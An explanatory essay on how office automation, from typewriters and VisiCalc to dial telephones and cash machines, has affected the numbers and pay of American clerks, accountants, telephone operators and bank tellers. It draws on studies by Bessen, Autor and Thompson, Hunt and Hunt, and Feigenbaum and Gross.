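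Bessen estimated the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth at 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers. Later, output per hour grew faster than consumption, and employment fell. American mills weaving cotton and man-made fibres had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Production jobs in steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Imports account for some of the losses, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

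The model fits the consumption figures very closely, but this is weaker support than it seems. Bessen assumed a distribution of values in which the elasticity always falls as the price falls, which guaranteed the direction of his results. A smooth curve will also often fit a series that rises for a century and then levels off. The early elasticities are more persuasive alongside the fact that employment grew while output per hour rose rapidly, which is hard to explain unless demand grew very fast. However, his three industries were among the great successes of their time, and a trade that never found a mass market would have been a weaker example.

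Bessen is cautious about extending the model to AI because new technologies may not meet the kind of demand that cloth and steel did. He limits his argument to the next 10 or 20 years, partly because markets where demand is elastic now, perhaps including financial services, could become saturated. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019), a companion study of the same three industries, concludes that today's technologies may make some industries shrink and others grow.

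### Why accountants can gain when clerks lose

Two kinds of work are complements when more of one makes people want more of the other. Records and interpretation are often complements, because an accountant can't advise on margins without figures, and cheaper figures make the advice cheaper to provide.

Suppose a monthly management report takes eight hours of a clerk's time at £20 an hour and two hours of an accountant's at £45, so it costs £250. Software that halves the clerk's hours cuts the cost by 32 per cent, to £170. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, firms order 78 per cent more reports. Accountants' work rises by the same proportion, but clerks' work falls by 11 per cent. Even if the elasticity is only 0.5, accountants have 21 per cent more work, while clerks have 39 per cent less.

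In this example, accountants gain work at any elasticity above zero, because each report still needs two hours of their time. Clerks gain work only if demand for reports grows enough to replace the hours they lost to the software. The result changes if the software also does part of the accountant's work, or if the manager uses the new screen instead of an accountant.

*How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) found both kinds of effect in 317 American occupations from 1980 to 2013. Bessen used the share of workers in each occupation who used a computer at work as a rough measure of automation. The average occupation's share was 42 per cent. After he adjusted for how easily employers could move the work abroad, that level of computer use was associated with employment growth 1.7 percentage points a year faster than no computer use.

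But occupations grew more slowly when other workers in the same industry used computers. Graphic designers with desktop publishing software, for example, took over work that typesetters used to do. When Bessen counted both effects, computer use was associated with extra growth of only 0.45 percentage points a year. Among the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, where 17 per cent of workers used computers, the combined effect was a loss of 0.43 points a year. Managerial and professional occupations, and those that require a degree, grew faster when others in their industry used computers more, as one would expect if cheaper clerical work makes their own work more useful.

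Office support and sales jobs grew more slowly where workers used computers more. Bessen suspects other causes, such as offshoring, or companies moving work from clerks at headquarters to managers in the regions. That may be right, but either change would still take work from existing clerks, and software probably helped make both possible.

File clerks are also at a disadvantage because they are paid less. In an earlier draft, Bessen compares a file clerk with an accountant who does some of the same routine arithmetic. The clerk may do more of it, but the accountant's time costs more, so an employer gains more by automating the accountant's share. Bessen found that an occupation's pay predicted its computer use better than the routineness of its work did. Well-paid occupations therefore tended to get the software first, which gave them the chance to take over work from others.

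Bessen cautions that the association is "not necessarily causal" (quoted by the economics blog Antidismal, 2016). He checked whether growing occupations simply bought more computers, and found that fast growth in one decade didn't predict more computer use in the next. Something else, such as the general expansion of business services, could still explain both the job growth and the computer use. An average across 317 occupations, from typesetters to managers, also can't show whether the elasticity for bookkeeping is above or below the break-even point.

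### Coal, iron and the Jevons paradox

People who expect AI to create office jobs often appeal to the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount used. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the British economist William Stanley Jevons argued that better engines and furnaces would not make Britain's coal last longer, because "it is the very economy of its use which leads to its extensive consumption."

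Jevons argued that if a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable and attracts new capital. The price of iron then falls, people buy more of it, and eventually so many more furnaces are running that together they use more coal than before. He reported that in Scotland, the coal used per ton of iron fell to less than a third, while total coal consumption rose tenfold. Iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold. The same arithmetic applies to jobs, with hours of work in place of coal.

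Jevons himself made the comparison with labour. He wrote that new machinery puts people out of work "for the moment", but that demand for the cheaper products eventually creates more employment than before, often for the same workers. His example was seamstresses, who he thought had gained from the sewing machine. He conceded that consumption might not always rise within a single branch of industry, but argued that progress in one branch would stimulate growth in others. Applied to office work, this supports growth in total employment, but not necessarily in bookkeeping jobs.

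Jevons didn't expect his paradox to apply to households, though people who cite him tend to leave this out. Households burned about a third of Britain's coal, and he thought that most of what they saved would stay saved, because people wouldn't heat their rooms several times over just because it had become cheap. The paradox applied to industry, where cheaper power made new things worth doing. He remarked that an early steam engine by Thomas Savery "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high", meaning that nobody could afford to run it. Firms that keep no proper accounts are in much the same position, since cheaper bookkeeping could lead them to start. The annual accounts that a firm has to file are more like household heating, since a firm has little reason to produce more of them when they become cheaper.

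Better software may not need a clerk, whereas a better steam engine still burned coal. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore requires not only elastic demand but also that technology be a poor substitute for the worker. The paper compares two elasticities of substitution, 0.5, where employers can't easily replace people with technology, and 5, where they can. It supposes that an upgrade doubles the technology's efficiency. On the standard formula, starting from equal amounts of labour and technology, the same output then needs a third less labour in the first case and about 82 per cent less in the second. If employers expand labour and technology in proportion, keeping everyone at work would require sales to rise by half in the first case and to more than five times their original level in the second.

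The paradox can also fail within a single job. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) includes a model of how workers divide their time between tasks. In the model, people who get better at a task spend more time on it only if it can substitute for their other tasks. If the job requires every task to be done to a certain standard, they finish that task sooner and spend the saved time on the others. Bookkeeping is mostly the second kind of job, because entering invoices well doesn't make up for failing to run payroll. A clerk whose software speeds up data entry will probably spend less time on it, and whether the job survives depends on how much other work there is.

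## What happened to bookkeepers and accountants after the spreadsheet?

The electronic spreadsheet is the usual example of software that destroyed some office jobs and created better ones. After it went on sale in 1979, the number of American bookkeeping clerks fell and the number of accountants rose. The commonly quoted figures for these changes come from counts that are easy to confuse, and they don't show how much of either change the spreadsheet caused.

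### Before and after VisiCalc

A spreadsheet used to be a large sheet of ruled paper, or several sheets taped together. *Episode 606* of Planet Money, an American public radio podcast about economics, describes calculations on these sheets that took an accountant or bookkeeper days (Kestenbaum and Goldstein, 2017).

Suppose the builders' merchant wants a cash forecast for next year, with monthly columns and lines for sales, timber, wages, total costs and the cash left at month's end. If wages go up from January, somebody has to rub out and replace twelve wage figures, twelve cost totals and twelve cash balances, because each month starts with the cash left from the one before. The yearly totals for wages and costs bring the count to 38 changes, and there are more if a larger sheet for the whole business uses the results. Allen Sneider, an accountant in Boston in the 1970s, said in the 2015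 radio report *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business* that a single small change could take a day.

In 1978 Dan Bricklin, a Harvard Business School student who had worked as a programmer, watched a lecturer redo sums by hand on a blackboard and imagined a board that would redo them itself. He wrote a program for the new Apple II, his friend Bob Frankston helped improve it, and VisiCalc went on sale on 17 October 1979. According to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*, other accounting programs had existed for years, but VisiCalc was the first with the kind of grid people still use. When the user changed one number, every figure that depended on it changed too. Sneider saw a prototype in a computer shop and became the first registered owner.

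Once a change took seconds, clients started asking for more changes. They wanted to know what would happen if the business hired more people, charged a little less or borrowed more. Sneider called this "the what-if game". Few clients would have paid for a day of erasing figures to answer one of these questions. Whole jobs in finance now consist of testing scenarios this way, and those jobs barely existed before.

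The spreadsheet also let people who weren't accountants do their own calculations. A casino used one to decide where to put its slot machines. A manager who can answer a what-if question alone needs an accountant less, so stories like Sneider's don't show whether accountants as a whole ended up with more work.

### Where the 400,000 and the 600,000 come from

In the BBC article, the economist and journalist Tim Harford gives the figures that people usually repeat, which he credits to Planet Money. Compared with 1980, the United States had 400,000 fewer accounting clerks and 600,000 more accountants. Harford doesn't give the totals or name the survey behind these figures. In the radio report, Goldstein gives no figures and says only that software replaced many clerks while accountants' jobs increased.

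The figure for clerks probably comes from the census. Autor and Thompson (2025) estimate in *Expertise*, using census records, that there were 1.62 million bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in 1980. Data USA's web page *Bookkeeping, accounting, & auditing clerks*, which uses the Census Bureau's yearly household survey, gives 1,238,172 for 2014, the last full year before the podcast first ran. The difference is about 380,000.

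Harford also writes that spreadsheet programs "put hundreds of thousands of accounting clerks out of work". The count doesn't support a claim that strong, because employers may instead have left jobs unfilled when clerks retired or moved on. In 2024 the clerks' average age was 49, and 39 per cent of them were between 50 and 64, as you would expect in an occupation that has been hiring few young people. Those ages don't rule out dismissals in the 1980s.

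### A count that seems to show no decline

The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives 1,613,400 jobs for these clerks in 2024, and Autor and Thompson give 1.62 million for 1980. The comparison suggests that the number of jobs barely changed in 44 years, and someone could cite it in good faith to argue that software never reduces office employment.

Comparing the Bureau's figure with the 1980 figure is a mistake, because the Bureau counts jobs, mostly as employers report them, while the 1980 figure counts people, based on how they describe themselves. For 2024, Data USA lists 1,172,268 clerks, about 441,000 fewer than the Bureau. That gap is nearly as large as the whole decline Autor and Thompson found between 1980 and 2018.

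| Source | What it counts | Year | Clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt, from the census | People | 1980 | 1,827,890 |
| Autor and Thompson, from the census | People | 1980 | 1.62 million |
| Data USA | People | 2014 | 1,238,172 |
| Autor and Thompson | People | 2018 | 1.11 million |
| Data USA | People | 2024 | 1,172,268 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Jobs | 2024 | 1,613,400 |

The first two rows differ by 200,000 even though they come from the same census. The higher figure is from *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986), a study of American office work since 1950. Autor and Thompson regrouped occupations to make the 1980 and 2018 categories match, which may account for the difference.

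The number of people who work as bookkeeping clerks has dropped by about a third since 1980. Autor and Thompson's two figures show a fall of 31 per cent by 2018, and the published census figure and Data USA's figure for 2024 show a fall of 36 per cent. These pairs are the safest to compare because the same people produced both figures in the same way, or as near to that as possible.

Some of that drop may only be a change in job labels. Hunt and Hunt, who blamed "title exaggeration" for the extra accountants in household surveys, thought it would do little harm to comparisons over time unless people's taste for such titles changed. But if Americans have become readier to call themselves accountants since 1980, part of the clerks' decline and part of the accountants' growth reflect only a change in how people describe their jobs. Evans, in *Predicting AI job exposure* (2026), adds that the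 census categories also change. The census counted 51,667 operators of billing, posting and calculating machines in 1980, but later dropped the category. Many of them probably kept doing much the same work under another name.

### The economy, the law and other software

Total employment grew by about two-thirds over the same period, from 97.6 million in the 1980 census to the 163.5 million the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports for 2025. If the number of clerks had grown at that rate, there would now be about three million, so the 400,000 figure understates how far they fell behind overall job growth.

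The number of accountants appears to have grown somewhat less than total employment since 1980. Subtracting Planet Money's gain of 600,000 from the household survey's 1,766,000 accountants and auditors in 2025 leaves about 1.17 million for 1980, which would mean growth of 51 per cent. This is only a rough check, because the 600,000 dates from about 2015 and may have changed since. Still, it suggests that accounting jobs only roughly kept up with the economy, which they might have done without spreadsheets.

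Software that did a day's work in seconds didn't reduce the number of accountants, as it should have if the amount of accounting had been fixed. Evans makes this argument about a whole century of calculating machines, mainframes and databases, during which the number of accountants kept rising. That is good evidence that people wanted much more accounting than they used to get. Lower prices may not be the only reason, though. Evans also notes that new accounting rules led to a one-off surge in the hiring of certified public accountants, and firms would have had to hire accountants to comply with new rules even if accounting hadn't become cheaper.

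The timing of the clerks' decline doesn't closely match the arrival of VisiCalc either, because the number of bookkeepers was already growing more slowly than total employment before anyone could buy an electronic spreadsheet. Using consistent definitions, Hunt and Hunt count 973,224 bookkeepers in 1960, 1,633,490 in 1970 and 1,804,374 in 1980. In the 1960s, when mainframe computers were spreading through large offices, the number of bookkeepers grew by 68 per cent and total employment by 18 per cent. In the 1970s, the number of bookkeepers grew by 10 per cent and total employment by 28 per cent.

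A good part of the fall in the number of bookkeeping clerks came after 2001. According to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Employed full time*, there were 1,133,000 full-time bookkeeping clerks that year. That is slightly more than Autor and Thompson's total for 2018, even though it excludes part-time and self-employed workers. By 2001 offices had many other programs, including accounting packages that post entries to the ledger. VisiCalc saved people from redoing arithmetic, but it couldn't post entries, and somebody still had to enter the invoices.

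Hunt and Hunt thought it plausible that small computers with accounting software explained why growth in bookkeeping had stalled by the early 1980s. But they wrote that for most clerical occupations, total employment figures can't show whether technology had a significant effect, or even in which direction.

More recently, the number of accountants has fallen too, for a different reason. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* cites a Bloomberg analysis that found 340,000 fewer accountants than five years earlier, more than half the gain Planet Money reported. Employers had the work but couldn't find the people, and fewer candidates were taking the certified public accountant exam than at any time since 2006. Meanwhile, firms that sell accounting, tax, bookkeeping and payroll services employed 15 per cent more people across all occupations in 2025 than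 in 2017, according to FRED's *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*. A fall in the number of people in an occupation doesn't by itself show that demand for their work has fallen.

### Why did the clerks' pay rise?

David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing there, have a theory that explains the clerks' pay as well as their numbers. They compare accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks, who keep track of goods. Both groups did a great deal of routine work in the 1970s that computers later took over, yet they fared differently. The pay figures below are adjusted for inflation.

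| Occupation | People, 1980 | People, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 per cent, compared with roughly 25 per cent for all workers. The number of inventory clerks nearly tripled, while their pay fell by 13 per cent.

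Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks computers took over. Accounting clerks lost mostly the easier part of their job, such as basic bookkeeping entries, and kept the problems that take training to solve. Fewer people can do that work, so the job pays more and employs fewer people. Inventory clerks lost the harder part, such as compiling inventories and working out prices. They kept the counting, stocking and weighing, which almost anyone can learn quickly, so more people could enter the occupation and pay fell.

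The theory assumes that workers must do every task in their occupation that a machine can't. In the formal model, each worker has a level of expertise between 0 and 1, and the hardest task in each occupation is rated on the same scale. Automation starts with the easiest tasks and moves up the scale. Until it reaches an occupation's hardest task, it makes the people in that occupation more productive and raises their pay. Once it reaches that task, the expertise the task required no longer matters, newcomers enter the occupation and pay falls.

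This model doesn't quite explain what happened to the bookkeepers. If automation takes only the easier tasks, the hardest one remains, so everyone who could do the job before still can. In the model, employment in such an occupation stays constant, falling only relative to occupations that have just become open to everyone. But the number of clerks fell by half a million while the workforce grew. The idea could still be right, but it explains the loss only with an added assumption. Some junior clerks may have only posted entries, or employers may have added harder tasks to the job.

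Autor and Thompson mention another possibility in a footnote, that employers may need fewer clerks because they already have all the bookkeeping they want. They rule this out in their model by assuming that the price elasticity of demand is above one, but they call the explanation "a plausible alternative interpretation".

The rise in pay seems to count against it, since you wouldn't expect pay to rise faster than average in an occupation that employers need less and less. But average pay can rise without anybody getting a raise. If an office has two junior clerks on $10 an hour and two senior clerks on $16, the average is $13. If the junior clerks leave, the average rises to $16. Autor and Thompson tried to separate this effect from actual raises across all the occupations they studied. They found signs of both, but their estimates weren't precise enough to tell how much each contributed.

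Multiplying the number of clerks by their hourly pay gives an hourly wage bill of about $21.2 million for 1980 and $20.2 million for 2018. If average hours didn't change, employers spent about 5 per cent less on these clerks in 2018 than in 1980. Demand for their work hadn't collapsed, but it hadn't kept pace with the economy, which had grown a great deal.

### Testing the theory on 303 occupations

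Two occupations are too few to establish much, so Autor and Thompson compared government job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations, which cover nearly all American workers. They measured expertise by the rarity of the words in each description. They reasoned that because the descriptions are written for job-seekers, a rare word like "conduit" appears only when it would be awkward to avoid.

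The index they used combines how often a word occurs in 60,000 samples of school and college reading with how widely it occurs across subjects. A rare word that belongs mainly to one subject, such as "elasticity", is a sign of expertise. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it could appear in any subject. They averaged the word scores to score each task, then averaged the task scores to score each occupation.

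The index is crude in places. "Mop" is uncommon in textbooks, so Autor and Thompson had to correct the index with a list of 3,000 words that most American ten-year-olds know. It also works badly for managers, whose job descriptions are full of phrases like "improve efficiency". But it does predict pay. In 2018, an occupation that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 36 per cent more, and a good part of the difference remained among occupations whose workers had similar education.

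The researchers used a language model to convert each task description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for descriptions that had similar meanings. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match in 1977. File clerks, for example, stopped operating keypunch machines and started entering data into computer systems.

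The results fit the theory on average. When an occupation's expertise score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its pay grew by about 2 per cent more than otherwise expected and its employment by about 5 per cent less. Separately from expertise, occupations that gained 10 per cent more tasks had about 14 per cent more employment. But changes in expertise alone accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in employment growth, so they are a poor predictor of employment growth in any single occupation, including bookkeeping.

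Employers may also change a job's tasks because the job is already growing or shrinking. To get around this, Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if the only change to its tasks had been losing all the routine ones it had in 1977. This predicted pay well, but it predicted employment only after they left out four occupations that had shrunk dramatically. Two of these, telephone operators and office machine operators, were office jobs. Typists and bank tellers were missing from the start because all their tasks were routine, so no tasks remained to score. Each omission has a reason, since the theory is about jobs that machines can only partly do, but the employment result provides little evidence about office jobs that machines can do almost entirely.

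### Adding clerks and accountants together

By Planet Money's figures, accountants gained 200,000 more jobs than clerks lost. Harford says comparing the two numbers isn't really the point, but people do it, usually to show that the spreadsheet created more jobs than it destroyed.

The household survey counted about three million clerks and accountants in 2025. If that is 200,000 more than in 1980, the two occupations together grew by about 7 per cent while total employment grew by two-thirds. The dates and surveys don't match exactly, but an error of a few hundred thousand would be too small to explain the difference. Clerks and accountants now make up a much smaller share of the American workforce than they did before the spreadsheet.

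Total employment in bookkeeping and accounting is evidence against the simplest version of the fixed-work argument, that every hour software saves is an hour of employment lost. Software has saved an enormous number of hours in accounting since 1980, yet about as many people work in these two occupations as before. This total can't show that spreadsheets created the accountants' jobs, because economic growth and new accounting rules would have created many of them anyway.

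The clerks who lost work did not necessarily become accountants, which usually takes a degree that most clerks don't have. In 2024 accountants earned $100,054 on average, according to Data USA's *Accountants & auditors*, and clerks earned $48,770. At those rates, the 600,000 additional accountants earn about three times as much in total as the 400,000 missing clerks would have, but there is little reason to think that much of that money went to the clerks who lost work.

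## What happened to clerical jobs as a whole?

Clerical workers include bookkeepers, secretaries, typists, file clerks, telephone operators and bank tellers. These occupations made up a growing share of American jobs for most of the twentieth century, until about 1980. The share has fallen since then, but the number of clerical jobs kept rising for roughly another twenty years. Most published figures are shares, which makes this growth easy to miss.

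### Shares and numbers of jobs

*Computerization of White Collar Jobs* (Dillender and Forsythe, 2022) reports that the share of American employment in the official category "office and administrative support" grew from less than 12 per cent in 1950 to nearly 17 per cent in 1980, and by 2016 had fallen to a level last seen in 1960. By 2019 it was back at the level of the 1950s, according to NBER's summary of their work, *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022).

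David Deming, an economist at Harvard, gives lower figures in *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*, an essay in his newsletter, Forked Lightning. He puts the share at 12.7 per cent at its peak in 1980 and 6.8 per cent in 2022. He counts financial clerks, typists and secretaries, and other back-office staff such as proofreaders, data entry keyers and general office clerks. The official category also includes dispatchers, couriers and mail carriers, among others, which probably explains most of the difference.

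Multiplying the shares by total employment gives rough numbers of people:

| Year | Official category | People | Deming's category | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | under 12% | about 7 million | | |
| 1980 | nearly 17% | 16.5 million | 12.7% | 12.4 million |
| 2015 | under 13% | about 19 million | | |
| 2022 | | | 6.8% | 10.8 million |

In Deming's category, clerical workers' share of employment fell by almost half, but their number fell by only about 13 per cent because total employment grew so much. In the official category, there were more clerical workers in 2015 than in 1980, though the number peaked between those years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey, clerical jobs fell by a fifth, from about 23 million in 2000 to 18.5 million in May 2023. Clerical workers are still the largest occupational group in the country, as Kinder points out in *The Invisible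 Disruption*.

Professional and managerial jobs grew far more than clerical jobs shrank. In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) put them at less than 10 per cent of all jobs in 1880 and about 45 per cent in 2024, or roughly 73 million people. In a forecasting model from the 1980s, professionals and managers numbered about 27.5 million in 1982, or 26 per cent of the workforce. The definitions differ, but no plausible correction would remove a gain of that size. Many of these people don't work in offices, and Deming and colleagues allow that some of the new managers may only have grander titles, but white-collar employment still grew a great deal while clerical work lost share.

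### Why typewriters added clerks and personal computers removed them

In 1900, typists and stenographers held less than 0.5 per cent of American jobs. By 1950 the figure, which now included secretaries, was 3 per cent. The workforce had also roughly doubled, so there were about twelve times as many of these workers, even though the typewriter had made each one much faster. People write by hand at about 30 words a minute, and the typewriter maker Remington used a public contest to show that a good typist could reach 100. At those speeds, keeping the same number of people busy would take more than three times as many pages, and businesses evidently produced at least that many.

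Forked Lightning explains the growth by what cheap writing made possible. Firms could keep accurate accounts of meetings and telephone calls, record every sale, and hold files on their customers. Typewriters can't write by themselves, so each extra page needed somebody at the keys, and the finished page then needed somebody to file it and find it again. (Carbon paper and stencils helped with copies, but only up to a point.)

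Clerical employment probably grew for other reasons besides cheaper pages. Michaels (2006), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination, and the Demand for Information Processing*, found that industries with a more complex division of labour employed more clerks throughout the twentieth century. A firm with many specialised departments has more to coordinate than a workshop. Part of the growth was also a change of label. Before 1910, the census classed all office workers as "clerks and copyists", and some of the new typists must have done work that copyists used to do by hand.

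The personal computer also made documents cheaper to produce, but a business could now produce more of them without hiring more clerks. If the builders' merchant wants to write to 200 customers, a typist who needs four minutes a letter will take more than thirteen hours. With a word processor, the typist writes the letter once and the program fills in the names. Writing to 2,000 customers instead takes almost no more of the typist's time. The typist can also correct a page without retyping it, and anyone in the office can search for last year's letter without asking a file clerk.

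Demand for written information remained elastic when computers replaced typewriters, and people now produce vastly more text and data than they did in 1980. But the hours of clerical work needed to copy, store and retrieve each document fell almost to nothing, so the increase in quantity could not make up for the lost work.

The timing fits this explanation only loosely. In 1984, four years after the clerical share peaked, only 46 per cent of secretaries used a computer at work. By 1989, 77 per cent did. Hunt and Hunt show that the share was already growing more slowly in the 1970s than in the 1950s, and that the first pause came during the deepest recession since the 1930s. Personal computers therefore can't have started the slowdown, but they are a good explanation for why the share never recovered.

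More direct evidence shows the same pattern as with the bookkeepers, with fewer jobs and higher requirements for those that remained. Dillender and Forsythe collected eight million job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. When a firm started asking for new software skills in a clerical job, it also asked for more education and added tasks from finance, accounting, law and management. They then compared local labour markets, predicting each area's software use from national trends and its past mix of jobs to avoid mistaking a local boom for an effect of software. Where software use was one standard deviation higher, clerical employment was about 1 percentage point lower, and clerical workers with degrees earned over 3 per cent more.

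### The telephone operators who lost their jobs

It is hard to say exactly when a computer takes over an office job. Telephone exchanges are easier to study because each one was automated on a known day.

Until the late 1910s, operators connected nearly every American telephone call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 about 2 per cent of the country's working women did this job, as did 4 per cent of those who were young, white and American-born. Mechanical switching let callers dial the number themselves. Once the equipment was ready, engineers could switch an exchange over in a few minutes. Operators still handled long-distance calls and enquiries, but AT&T, the dominant telephone company, expected to need up to 80 per cent fewer of them in large cities.

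Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to find out when each city switched. Their main comparison covers 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. Larger cities tended to switch first, so they adjusted for population. Some of the timing was close to accidental. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, switched in 1939.

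To learn what happened to the operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find the same women in the next census, ten years later. This is normally very hard because most women changed their names when they married. They were able to follow about 27,500 operators by using family trees that descendants had put together on a genealogy website. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood, in cities that switched and cities that didn't.

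Women who had been operators in a city that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a reduction of about a third. Few of them found other work with the telephone company or at a private switchboard. Those who were over 25 at the start were about 7 points less likely to have any job at all. Those who were still working were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than they would otherwise have been expected to, and were 10 points more likely to have moved down to a lower-paying occupation. (These figures use typical pay for each occupation, since the census didn't ask about wages until 1940.)

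In 1933, Ethel Best of the US Women's Bureau reported on 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 worked elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and restaurants. The other 27, about a third, had no reported job. Many of those with work had been unemployed for a while and now earned less than before.

These losses would probably have been larger in an occupation where people stayed longer. AT&T's operators left at a rate of up to 40 per cent a year anyway, many of them to get married. Today's bookkeeping clerks are mostly older, so they are more like the operators over 25, who did worst.

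### Where the next generation found work

The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent as soon as a city switched. This closed off one of the most common first jobs for girls who were still at school. Yet when they reached working age, they were about as likely to have a job as young women in cities that had not switched.

Feigenbaum and Gross measured how the occupations of young, white, American-born working women changed after a switch:

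| Occupation | Change in share, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 |
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 |
| Beauty-parlour workers | +0.12 |
| Office machine operators | +0.05 |
| Other office clerks | −0.26 (could be chance) |

Shares have to add up to 100, so some occupations had to gain when the operators' share fell. But secretarial work and restaurants gained far more than the roughly 0.18 and 0.06 points they would have gained if young women had spread out across the existing occupations. Women in their early twenties were more likely to become secretaries, and teenagers were more likely to become waitresses, which paid less.

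New secretarial and office-machine jobs replaced less than two-fifths of the lost operator jobs. Jobs in restaurants and beauty parlours made up for most of the rest. Employment among young women therefore held up even though clerical work shrank, and a young woman who would have been an operator was more likely to become a waitress than a typist.

The finding that employment didn't fall is uncertain. The best estimate is a change of 0.03 percentage points in the proportion of young women with jobs, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.8 points to a gain of about 0.9. The lost operator jobs came to 0.66 points, which is within that range, so it is possible that none of them were replaced, though the middle estimate is the most likely value. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no general fall in young women's pay, but could not rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction.

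They also looked at why employers hired these women. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for people who had become easier to hire. Cheaper telephone calls do not explain the hiring, since dialling did little for productivity. The newcomers also did not push other groups out of secretarial and restaurant work. The outcome seems to have depended on circumstances, as job losses tended to outweigh the new hiring in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, and where the Great Depression had weakened demand.

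AT&T switched to dial telephones slowly, converting 32 per cent by 1930, 60 per cent by 1940 and the last of them in 1978. In a separate study of the company, Feigenbaum and Gross found that operators' work was so closely tied to the rest of the business that AT&T had to reorganise around the new machines first, and that automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets. The slow pace gave most local labour markets time to adjust, even though each exchange changed over in minutes.

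### Clerks and managers in the 1970s

Large companies had computers long before secretaries did. In *The Impact of Computers on the Employment of Clerks and Managers* (1986), the labour economist Paul Osterman used a national survey of computer installations to compare industries between 1972 and 1978. He expected computers to take over some clerical work, but also to lower costs, so that firms produced more, and to lead firms to reorganise in ways that needed more staff.

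Osterman found that industries lost many clerks and managers in the first few years after computers arrived. Employment in both groups then rose again, but the net loss was still substantial at the end of the period. Osterman took the recovery as evidence of "bureaucratic reorganization". For example, a firm that can produce more reports may well create a department to deal with them. Six years is too short to tell whether the recovery would have continued, and it is hard in a study of this kind to separate the recovery from the effects of other changes in those industries.

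Losses among managers are compatible with the fast growth in their numbers nationally, because an industry with many computers can have fewer managers than it would have had without them and still have more than it used to. Hunt and Hunt found the same pattern for clerks in finance, the industry that had gone furthest with office computers. Between 1972 and 1982, clerks became a smaller share of the finance workforce, which on its own would have reduced their numbers. But growth in the industry and in the economy added more than six times as many clerical jobs as the falling share removed.

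### Cash machines and bank tellers

People who think automation creates jobs often point to bank tellers, whose numbers grew for decades after banks installed cash machines. Early figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics support them, showing a little under half a million tellers in 1982, roughly the same number in 2000, and about 600,000 in the late 2000s.

Bessen explains this by the cost of running a branch. Between 1988 and 2004, the average number of tellers in an urban branch fell from about 20 to 13. This made branches cheaper to open, and banks opened 43 per cent more of them in urban areas. The remaining tellers spent less time counting out cash and more time selling the bank's other services.

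Reducing the number of tellers per branch from 20 to 13 is a cut of 35 per cent, so banks would have needed 54 per cent more branches to keep the same number of tellers. With 43 per cent more, they would have had about 7 per cent fewer tellers. New branches therefore offset most of the effect of cash machines, but something else must account for the growth in teller jobs. Some of the branches would probably have opened anyway, because in the 1990s the United States relaxed its limits on banks operating in more than one state.

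The number of tellers fell after the late 2000s, to well under 400,000 by the early 2020s. Online and mobile banking is a likelier cause than cash machines, which had already been around for forty years when the decline began. A cash machine does part of a teller's work and makes a branch cheaper to run, but a banking app gives customers less reason to visit a branch at all. Demand for branches had protected tellers' jobs, so the number of jobs fell when that demand did.

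Forecasts of bank teller jobs made in the early 1980s were wrong, some too high and others too low. According to Hunt and Hunt, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected 613,000 tellers by 1995, while the economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin expected 404,000. Hunt and Hunt made no forecast themselves. They called the outlook "extremely cloudy" because customers still used teller machines mostly to withdraw cash, and nobody knew whether they would give up dealing with a person.

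### What forecasters expected in the 1980s

Hunt and Hunt reviewed four forecasts of clerical employment: the Bureau's, Leontief and Duchin's, one by Matthew Drennan covering six industries with many office workers, and one by David Roessner and his colleagues at Georgia Tech covering banking and insurance.

| Forecast | Clerical jobs in | Period | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
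| Bureau of Labor Statistics | All industries | 1982–95 | 18.7 million | 23.7 million | +26% |
| Leontief and Duchin | All industries | 1982–95 | 18.0 million | 17.8 million | −1% |
| Drennan | Six office industries | 1978–90 | 3.1 million | 4.2 million | +34% |
| Roessner | Banking and insurance | 1980–2000 | 2.0 million | 1.4 million | −31% |

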